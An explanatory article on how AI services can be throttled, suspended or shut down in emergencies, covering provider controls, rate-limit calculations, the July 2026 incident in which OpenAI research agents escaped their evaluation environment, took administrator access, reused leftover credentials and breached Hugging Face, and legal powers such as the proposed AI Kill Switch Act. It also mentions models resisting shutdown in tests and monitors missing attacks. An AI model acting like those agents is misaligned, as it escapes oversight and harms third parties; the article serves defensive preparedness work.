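# Slowing or stopping AI services and running critical infrastructure by hand during an emergency

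## What does it mean to contain an AI service during an incident?

An AI service is an AI model that a provider runs and offers through an app, a programming interface or a cloud platform. Containing the service during an incident means limiting what it does, or what people can do with it, until the danger has passed. The provider may throttle the service by cutting the rate of requests, the number of users or the computing power available to it. The provider may also close the service to some users or stop it altogether. Hospitals, banks, utilities and railways that rely on the service then need a fallback, which may be an older model, another provider, automation without AI, or people.

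In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, suggests that continuity and containment measures might include "slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control". The op-ed does not explain how to do either. The measures are part of a playbook that he asks governments to agree on before they need it, along with common triggers and a severity scale, a global co-ordinator, fast incident reporting between countries and companies, and crisis messages over authenticated analogue channels such as radio. The op-ed appeared no later than December 2025, probably in *TIME*, since the Centre for International Law, NUS, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, calls a later article his second op-ed for that magazine.

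Other bodies have since asked for similar tools. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, lists model shutdown protocols and circuit breakers among the technical tools a crisis response requires. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending the country's general emergency framework to advanced AI. That framework has phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery. The United States has no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society's *AI security policy*. However, California and New York now require companies to report AI incidents, as does the EU.

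Proposals differ on when emergency measures should apply. Truby reserves the term "AI emergency" for exceptional events in which AI's development, use or malfunction threatens grave harm across borders that no country could manage alone. He would include events where officials merely suspect that AI is involved, because proof may come late or never. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published in October 2026, calls for a stricter standard for US state governors, who would need objective, verifiable findings before invoking emergency powers. Under that standard, a laboratory's internal warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny. Much of this disagreement depends on the measure being considered, since a provider can undo an hour of mistaken throttling, but commandeering private property, which many state emergency laws allow, is much harder to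 justify on a suspicion.

### From model weights to the end user

Every AI service depends on model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The provider loads the weights onto servers in a data centre, which use them to compute an output for each request, a process called inference. Stopping inference stops the service but leaves the model intact, so the provider can restart the service later.

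Some people reach the servers through the provider's own app. Businesses more often use a programming interface, which lets their software send requests and receive answers automatically. Cloud companies also resell access to other developers' models, so a customer may have a contract with the cloud company and no dealings with the developer. Software firms use the interface to build products, such as a tool that summarises patient notes. They also build agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and act on its outputs by sending emails, changing records or approving payments.

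Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software from a small vendor. The vendor sends its requests through a cloud company, which passes them to a model from a developer in another country. If the developer withdraws the model, the hospital's scheduling stops working properly, even though the hospital has no contract with the developer and may not know which model the software used. At most, the hospital has a contractual claim against the vendor, which cannot bring the model back.

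Withdrawal can also cut off customers whom nobody meant to affect. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that the company had to disable access for everyone because it could not separate American users from others. How precisely a provider can contain a service depends on what it knows about the end users, and it tends to know less about them with each reseller or product in between.

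The damage from withdrawing a model is harder to estimate. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* (September 2026) calls for that designation partly because a handful of models now serve many sectors. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, expects that losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight. But Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, says in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that AI is still usually an accelerator and seldom a core component of an application. On his account, most organisations would slow down without it but carry on. A firm can only find out which of these general judgements applies to it by tracing its own chain of dependencies.

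Sources also disagree about how far a stop can reach. According to Mondaq, nearly all AI systems currently run in third-party data centres, so disconnecting the user or the data centre is effective. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point objects, in ITPro's piece on kill switches, that AI also runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". They are largely describing different systems. The biggest commercial models run on servers that their providers control or rent, but smaller models can be downloaded onto a laptop. Stopping one of those remotely requires a way into the device that the owner has not disabled.

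### What the provider does and what the operator does

Containment therefore involves both the provider, which acts on the service, and the operator, the organisation that depends on it. The operator has to keep its own work going and deal with whatever the AI had already started.

The second task is easy to overlook. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, so somebody has to check whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to block. Stopping the agent also does not correct customer records it has already altered. The same article reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and disconnect agents from the servers running their models, because ending the agent's own process may not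 be enough. An operator can do some of this without the provider, if it knows which systems its agents can reach.

Many operators are not even ready to stop their own agents. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells data security software, so it has an interest in the finding. In the same article, Darren Guccione, who heads the security company Keeper, argues that organisations are themselves responsible for continuing the work their agents were doing. He also argues that smaller firms are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

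These duties are greatest for critical infrastructure, the systems and services whose failure would soon endanger lives or halt much of the economy. Examples include electricity, water, transport, health care and payments. Many of these depend on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Much of this technology is conventional automation, which follows fixed rules and uses no learned model. For example, a pump may start whenever the water in a tank falls below a set level.

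Losing an AI service and switching to manual control are separate events. If a power company uses an AI service only to forecast demand, its engineers have to estimate demand some other way when the service stops, but the automatic controls on its network keep working. In manual operation, people run the process through their own decisions and actions, whether from a control room, at the equipment or on paper. This becomes necessary when the automation has also stopped or people can no longer trust it.

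### Malfunction, misuse, theft and loss of control

The term *AI incident* covers events that have little in common for the people who must respond to them. According to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, The Future Society sorts these events into failures of safety and reliability, breaches of security and privacy, and malicious use, each with its own institutional response. Loss of control needs its own category because it can defeat measures that work well against the others.

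In a malfunction, the model or the system around it gives wrong outputs, and nobody is deliberately keeping the fault in place. The provider can usually go back to an earlier version or switch off the faulty feature. But if the AI acts on physical equipment, the operator may not have time to wait for the provider. In Computertrends' *Chybující AI?*, a Czech trade article, Wam Voster, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, describes a hypothetical case in which a misconfigured model on a power grid mistakes rising demand for instability and disconnects whole regions. He recommends an override that only authorised operators can use. He also predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028.

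In a misuse incident, the service works as its maker intended, and the problem is the person using it. The narrowest remedy is to block that person's account or the kind of request involved, which spares everyone else. This works only if the provider can identify the offender. If an attacker spreads requests over many accounts or goes through a reseller, the provider may have to choose between a broad restriction and none.

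Shutting down the official service is nearly useless once somebody has stolen the model's weights, because paying customers lose access while the thief's copy keeps running. It makes sense, then, that *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes protecting weights in its recommendations on containment, though most of that work has to happen before any incident. After a theft, the remaining option is to restrict the thief's access to computing power. If an intruder gets into the provider's systems or a customer's account without taking the weights, the incident is easier to contain, because the provider can cancel the stolen credentials and take the affected parts offline until it has checked them.

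Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or operator and control is hard to regain. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices, and that ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers. The developer could switch off every machine it owns and the copy would keep running. To stop it, someone has to find the copy, identify the cloud company and have the legal power to make the company act.

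OpenAI says that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 its models got past controls that should have kept them off the internet, and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gulf News adds that these were research models with reduced safeguards and that, according to OpenAI, its products kept working and customer data was unaffected. SC Media reports that the agents took 17,600 actions over about four and a half days and also got into accounts on four other public services. Withdrawing OpenAI's public products would have cut off its customers without stopping those agents. Containing the agents would have meant halting their inference, cutting their network access and cancelling any credentials they had picked up.

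Mengesha and colleagues also tried to estimate how often containment matters. They listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as mobilising its institutions or containing a model's deployment, and rated 13 of them against a library of 28 scenarios. Mobilising institutions ranked near the top under most decision rules. When the team counted only measures that would change the course of the crisis without backfiring, mobilising institutions dropped to 4% of scenarios and containing deployment rose to 32%, the highest share. On these ratings, most crises do not depend on containing deployment, but in those that do, little else works as well. The team supplied the ratings itself, at most two for each measure, and calls the numbers illustrative.

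All this assumes that responders know what kind of incident they face. Truby expects the first signs to look like a generic outage or a security failure, with AI's role becoming clear only later, if at all. Until then, the better measures are those that help under several diagnoses. Cutting an agent's access to payments and outside networks limits the harm whether the agent is faulty, hijacked or out of control, and people can still use the model for questions and drafts. Returning to an earlier version, however, helps only if the cause is a recent fault.

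### Deliberate halts and accidental outages

A deliberate halt of an AI service looks the same to its users as a breakdown. ITPro's article on disaster recovery reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of around two to three hours in early September 2026. A customer who had planned to switch from one of the three to another could have found the alternative disrupted too. Accidental outages are therefore useful evidence about halts, because they show who depends on a service and which fallbacks work. But outages of a few hours don't show the effects of a much longer halt, since staff can put off a good deal of work until the afternoon that they could not put off for a month.

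Failures that did not involve AI are also useful evidence, though the comparison is looser. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and financial institutions around the world. It showed how widely one supplier's mistake can affect organisations that have nothing else in common. But the update crashed the computers themselves, whereas withdrawing an AI service leaves them running without one of their functions.

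Unlike an accidental outage, a halt is deliberate, so the decision-maker can choose the hour, warn hospitals and utilities, slow the service in stages before stopping it, exempt certain users and set conditions for resuming it. A halt may also last far longer, because it continues until somebody is satisfied that the danger is over, while an accidental outage ends when engineers find the fault.

These advantages exist only if people have prepared them. The June 2026 suspension was deliberate, but according to Mondaq it cut off the United Kingdom without any warning, so its effect on British users was much like that of a breakdown. An emergency may leave no time for notice, and in a case of misuse or loss of control, a public warning could help the wrong party. A provider can decide in advance whom it will tell first, which users it will keep connected and what users should switch to. Mengesha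 and colleagues judged that in the vast majority of cases, a government could not deploy the measures they rated quickly enough in a crisis unless it had prepared them beforehand.

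## What can a provider slow, restrict or switch off?

Most measures a provider can prepare leave the service running. The provider can block one customer, cap the number of requests, remove a tool or send people to an older model, and has to stop a model completely only when these are not enough. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), brought the options together in one scheme. A deployment correction is a change a developer makes to a model's availability or abilities after release, in response to a risk.

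O'Brien and colleagues argued that tests before release would never find every danger. Some problems appear only once a model is working with other software and real users. Users also find ways to make a released model more capable, for example by running it in a loop so that it can carry out long tasks. O'Brien and colleagues therefore adapted the routine that security teams follow after a computer intrusion: prepare, monitor, respond and recover. They listed five groups of response measures: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its features, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the scheme and stressed that a developer also needs thresholds for acting and continuous logging and monitoring.

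The five groups are only roughly in order of severity, since a ban on high-stakes uses could hurt a hospital more than a modest rate limit would. For an emergency, it is more useful to order the measures by how much of the service remains.

### From one account to the whole service

Providers publish few timings, so the speeds below are rough estimates. They cover only the technical step, not the time needed to find the problem and decide what to do.

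| Measure | What it stops | What keeps running | How fast it acts | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account or pattern of use | Requests from that account or of that kind | Everything else, including the offender's other accounts | Seconds to minutes | The account holder, and honest users whose requests fit the pattern |
| Rate limit | Requests above the cap | Requests below the cap, harmful ones included | Minutes | Heavy users |
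| Cutting computing power | Part of the service's total output | The rest, more slowly | Minutes | Everyone, unless some customers have priority |
| Disabling a tool or capability | Actions that need it, such as browsing or running code | Answers and drafts | Minutes for a switch, weeks for retraining | Products that rely on the tool |
| Routing to an older model | Use of the newer model's extra abilities | The service, at lower quality | Seconds, if automatic | People whose work needs the newer model |
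| Suspending a model | New outputs from that model | The provider's other models | Minutes on one platform, longer across several | All users of that model |
| Stopping all inference | All outputs from the provider's servers | Copies elsewhere, and actions that agents have already set off | Minutes to days | All customers |
| Securing or deleting weights | Restarting or copying the model from that store | Copies elsewhere | Hours to days | Nobody further, if the model has already stopped |

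Blocking an account is quick because the provider already checks which account each request comes from. Blocking a single offender is harder when they use the service through another company's product, because blocking that company cuts off all its users. The provider can ask the company to find the offender, but it must then rely on the company's records and wait for an answer.

The opposite approach is an allowlist, which names the customers who keep their access when others lose it. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, people misuse a model in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer caps prompts per hour for everyone except customers it had already approved, such as emergency services and energy companies, and lifts the cap several months later. An allowlist is weak protection against attackers who are good at stealing accounts. In a second scenario, attackers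 use another company's leaked model to get past the developer's safeguards. The developer considers keeping its approved customers connected, but withdraws the model from everyone because it concludes that the attackers could break into those accounts too.

Companies that run agents can buy similar controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no independent test of that claim.

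A provider can cap requests separately for each customer. It can also cut the computing power behind the service, which affects all customers at once because fewer servers must handle the same requests. Answers slow down and some requests fail. A provider might do this when it cannot tell which accounts are causing the trouble. It can spare hospitals or emergency services by handling their requests first, if it knows which requests are theirs.

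Disabling a tool is often a better choice when a model's actions are dangerous but its answers are harmless. O'Brien and colleagues also list smaller restrictions, such as resetting a session after a set number of prompts, reducing how much text the model can take in at once, and preventing customers from training it further. Removing a dangerous ability from the model is slower and less certain. They note that one common method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the ability to produce them.

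Some restrictions can be set before an incident. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* recommends giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. If an agent can read a database but not change it, responders have less to switch off.

A provider can route requests to an older model so that people can keep working. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic brought the model back with new classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, the changes block most uses of the technique that had prompted the restrictions, and users who attempt something similar get a less capable model. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers may also catch more harmless requests. A customer whose request is wrongly flagged gets a weaker answer,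 which is usually better than no answer. But this method depends on the older model being safe. O'Brien and colleagues advise withdrawing previous versions as well when the developer does not know whether they share the problem.

Companies have suspended whole models before. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies would be more hesitant to suspend a model once it was part of many applications. Tay and Galactica are therefore poor guides to the disruption that suspending a widely used model would cause today.

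Stopping all inference is difficult because the most capable systems run across many computers. As Axios puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." The provider has to stop the servers that answer customers and any copies that its own staff are training, testing or using. It might close the public service within minutes but need days to find everything else.

Once a model has stopped, the provider can move its weights to restricted storage, change the encryption keys and limit who may load the weights. It can also delete them, which prevents a restart from those files but stops investigators from testing the model that caused the incident. Storing the weights securely allows that testing, but someone could later steal or misuse them. O'Brien and colleagues also propose a moratorium that bars the developer from releasing the model again until independent reviewers approve.

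People can order any of these measures, or software can trigger them. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where a failure would spread quickly or a company might be tempted to ignore its own threshold. They would keep manual triggers for problems that the monitoring misses and decisions that need careful thought. Blocking one session by mistake does little harm, so that decision is easier to automate than suspending a model that hospitals depend on.

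### How much time does throttling gain?

Throttling can slow a harmful job before anyone knows who is behind it. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 calls to a model. At 1,000 calls a minute, the job takes 10 minutes. If the provider lowers the cap to 50 calls a minute, the job takes 200 minutes, and the provider has gained 190 minutes. The calculation is:

time to finish = calls needed ÷ (number of accounts × calls per minute for each account)

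The extra time prevents harm only if the provider can notice the job, decide what to do and block it before it ends. OpenAI's new rules for its own research give a rough idea of how long that might take. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour, and the staff must pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If a provider handled a customer's job at this pace, and its monitors detected the job immediately, it would stop the job after an hour. An attacker making 1,000 calls a minute would have finished 50 minutes earlier, while one making 50 calls a minute would have made only 3,000 of the 10,000 calls.

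An attacker can undo the gain by spreading the job over several accounts, each of which stays within the cap.

| Accounts, each at 50 calls a minute | Combined calls per minute | Time to finish 10,000 calls | Calls made within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200 minutes | 3,000 |
| 3 | 150 | 67 minutes | 9,000 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 minutes | 10,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 20 minutes | 10,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 10,000 |

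If the attacker uses three accounts, the provider has about seven minutes to spare. With four accounts the provider is too late, and with 20 the job runs as fast as it did before the cap. The provider could apply one cap to all of a person's accounts, but it would need identity checks or other evidence to link them. It could also cap the total number of calls to the model or, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, the number of users or applications. An attacker cannot get around a total cap by opening more accounts, but honest customers have to share it.

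How much throttling helps also depends on the kind of harm. If every call produces one fraudulent message, stopping a 10,000-call job after 3,000 calls prevents 7,000 messages. If the harm comes only at the end, when the attacker finds a flaw in a bank's software, stopping at the same point may prevent all of it. If the attacker needs only 40 calls, a cap of 50 calls a minute makes no difference.

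The cap would also slow honest users. A hospital that summarises 3,000 patient notes overnight would wait an hour instead of three minutes, which would hardly matter. An emergency call centre that normally sends 400 requests a minute would be able to send only 50. Because a uniform cap does the most harm to work that cannot wait, exemptions for urgent services matter more than the exact limit.

Detection is probably the weakest part of the calculation. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. Anthropic's own tests support this. Axios reports that the company ran its automated monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks of its own design. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. METR, a research organisation that tests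 AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Delaying an attack by minutes does not help if nobody notices it for days. The activity that led to the Hugging Face breach began on 8 July 2026, and OpenAI began to contain it on 20 July. In those 12 days, a single account capped at 50 calls a minute could have finished the 10,000-call job more than 80 times.

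### How OpenAI contained its agents in July 2026

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared internal service. They took the service offline that day and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

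According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems, which took place between 11 and 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led it to identify whose agents they were, and it took its first containment measures the next day.

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the active evaluations and blocked them from restarting. In the first hours, responders shut down six workloads the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents were using to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had set up. OpenAI also cut outbound network access for the whole research environment involved. It contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced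 two of them.

Shutting down the models themselves took longer. By 23 July OpenAI had, by its own account, shut down all workloads that used the family of internal research models and locked down their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the research model mainly responsible and for models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It now allows workloads to restart one at a time, with restricted network access and extra monitoring.

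Ten days passed between the alert and the shutdown of the last known version. Conditions were unusually favourable, because OpenAI controlled the research environment and the model had no outside customers. A provider that had to withdraw a public model from several platforms, and warn hospitals first, could well need longer to find every running copy. The timings come from OpenAI's own report, although outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings.

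OpenAI kept its products available, although GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, had also taken part in the intrusion. Preliminary experiments suggest that an automated reviewer OpenAI offers with its coding product would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. If that finding is right, it was reasonable to treat the research model more severely than the public service. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company had permanently deactivated the rogue model, according to a reporter's notes reproduced in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

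OpenAI has since announced faster ways of stopping such activity. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. The company is also developing a system that would end an evaluation automatically if staff do not respond quickly, and tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task. Axios quotes OpenAI's eventual goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

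OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but on 27 June the company received an alert and let the run continue. The rule that staff must pause the work if they cannot rule out real danger may therefore be more useful than the earlier warning. The automatic measures are also mainly for research and evaluation, so hospitals and utilities can learn little from them about how OpenAI would withdraw a public service.

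### What developers promise in public

In August 2026 several outlets reported an assessment by Guidelight AI Standards, which found that AI developers say little about how they would handle a model that escaped human control. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), which credits TechCrunch's Rebecca Bellan with the report, Guidelight, an organisation that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, compared Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI against six priority practices, using only public material. OpenAI scored highest, with three out of five, because it had repeatedly paused or stopped work after incidents and described what it would require before restarting, but Guidelight could not identify a formal public plan even for OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta came last.

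Inc. Russia explains that Guidelight was looking for containment plans, meaning protocols that take effect when a company detects a model trying to get around human control. Such a plan states which access rights the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when the company must shut it down completely. A general promise to monitor a model and take suitable action would not meet this definition.

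The companies' replies do not show how much they have prepared privately. OpenAI said it has used its process for restricting permissions, suspending workloads, limiting deployment or taking a model offline. Google said the assessment did not cover all its safety measures, but did not say whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer cited by Inc. Russia, thinks companies avoid precise public commitments partly because they could be sued for misleading advertising if they broke one. The lack of a public plan is therefore weak evidence that a company has no plan, but it still leaves hospitals and power companies unable to prepare for the procedure the company would follow.

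The frameworks that developers published in 2025 were mostly about whether to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine set conditions for halting deployment plans. Those conditions deal more with releasing a model than with withdrawing one that customers already use. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's promise that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Customers can't tell from this whether to expect a rate limit or a complete withdrawal.

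In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* found no public plan from OpenAI or Meta for controlling a model that tried to undermine human oversight, but under Google DeepMind's framework, developers should test their controls against such a model. By 2026 companies were publishing more about monitoring. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described a system that can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. According to Axios, Anthropic has focused more on testing whether such monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. OpenAI has now published more about stopping a model, but only after an incident forced it to.

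The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require large developers to be technically able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### Where the provider's control ends

None of these measures works on a model that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their scheme because they considered the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them. The developer can take down the download page and stop offering updates, but existing copies keep running on other people's computers. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertise them as having no guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. These figures measure how widely such models circulate, but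 not how many people use them or how dangerous they are, and ThreatDown sells protection for the computers on which they might run.

A provider can also have trouble reaching all the copies of a closed model. Customers can use Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms. After the US government lifted its restrictions, Anthropic restored access for its own users and promised to restore it on the three cloud platforms as quickly as possible. A suspension could be just as uneven if each platform has to act separately, and a user who loses access on one platform may move to another. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to take particular care with partners that have access to the weights, and to provide for deployment corrections in their contracts with customers.

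Stopping an AI agent can also leave a task half finished. Suppose an agent is moving 5,000 customer records to a new database and loses access to its model after 3,000. The company now has two incomplete databases, and if it restarts the task from the beginning, it may duplicate the first 3,000 records. The model's provider usually cannot repair this, because the records and the log of what the agent did are on the company's systems. If there is time, the provider can refuse new tasks and let current ones reach a safe stopping point, unless the agents themselves are the danger.

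Agents may also leave behind things that can still be used after the agents have stopped. On 19 July, in OpenAI's research environment, agents running a different internal model found access material from the earlier incident and used it to regain administrator rights. Responders therefore had to remove accounts and rebuild systems as well as stop the models. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a provider also needs controls that the model cannot reach or change.

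A provider that deletes its own weights after a theft loses the best means of studying the stolen copy. In O'Brien and colleagues' leaked-model scenario, a second company obtains a copy of the model and uses it to train its defences.

Hardware controls might eventually help. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid authorisation, so that somebody could withdraw computing power even from a copied model. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need much better protection against people trying to get around them. The countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all such chips.

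## Who can order an AI service to be slowed or stopped?

A provider can throttle or stop its own service without anyone's permission, though it may owe its customers notice or compensation. Customers can stop using the service at any time. If the provider refuses to act, acts too slowly or does not accept that there is an emergency, somebody else needs the legal power to make it act. Governments can sometimes adapt a general power, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Laws written for this purpose are rarer, and the two most detailed are still proposals.

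| Law or proposal | Who gives the order | When they can give it | What they can order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident such as loss of control | Any proportionate action, up to shutdown | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| UK last-resort clause | Secretary of State | When AI has helped compromise an important network and the risk is catastrophic | Shutdown of a data centre or AI system | Proposed amendment, opposed by the government |
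| EU AI Act | European Commission, for general-purpose models | When it considers a measure necessary and appropriate | Fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force |
| Chinese law | Regulators or the State Council | After a serious violation, or during a major security incident | Suspension of a service, or limits on a region's networks | In force |

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. bill by the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to contain its AI. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already helps operators of critical infrastructure defend their computers.

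The bill applies only to large models from large companies. The computing power used to develop the model must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must offer the technology to others, for example through a programming interface, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. A company that builds somebody else's model into its own system can also be covered, so a cloud company that resells a model might need its own kill switch.

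These thresholds leave gaps. If the department goes by current cloud prices, a model could drop below the $100 million line as computing gets cheaper, without becoming any safer. A developer that gives its model away for download may earn almost nothing from it. The department could close some of these gaps itself, because it would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, taking account of what the models can do and how developers make the weights available.

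Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model gets out of control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

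None of these incidents count if they happen during structured testing. The loss-of-control definition sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, and the company would have to report this to the department within 15 days. The list leaves out a person stealing model weights, and misuse would usually count only after it had caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

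A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut the technology down. It would also have to be able to suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that it or the department considered risky. The bill does not require the ability to throttle, although *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* includes throttling in its summary of the bill. The bill mentions throttling only as an example of a measure in a graduated response, and the department must consider whether to require such a response when it writes the detailed rules. A graduated response is a set of measures ordered from mild to severe and matched to the gravity and urgency of an incident. The bill's other examples are disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown, and moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The department must also consider whether a measure could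 disrupt critical infrastructure.

The department could consider all this and still require only the abilities to block and stop. In an emergency the Secretary could order any proportionate action, including throttling, but a company that had never built the controls might only be able to stop the service completely. Transfer to a backup may be the most valuable measure in the bill for a hospital, but it is optional. The department would have 90 days to write the binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, so companies might have to comply before they had any guidance on how to do so.

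Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so a credible warning is not enough. The company must then tell users how the order might affect them where practicable, confirm that it has complied, and preserve the model's operating records and weights. The duty to preserve the weights would stop the company from deleting the evidence. The department must check compliance, for example through an audit or an on-site inspection, and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

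A company that disagrees with an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. A request that goes unanswered for five days counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill does not require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first, and does not specify whether the court could suspend the order while it considers the case. The bill gives customers no right of appeal, and sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the service.

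The department could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it ignored an order, ten times the maximum for other breaches. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so it could hardly afford to disobey. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $137 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to stop. Being taken to court by the Attorney General is probably the greater threat to a company of that size.

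Lieu introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, and U.S. Congress records show no further action. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Lieu would have to reintroduce it.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu's draft bill is time-stamped 13 July 2026, the last day of the intrusion into Hugging Face and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. Whoever drafted the bill therefore probably did not have the attack in mind, so the attack is a fair test of the bill's wording.

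The attack began in a cybersecurity evaluation, and the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out of the test environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running. Congress could settle the point by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

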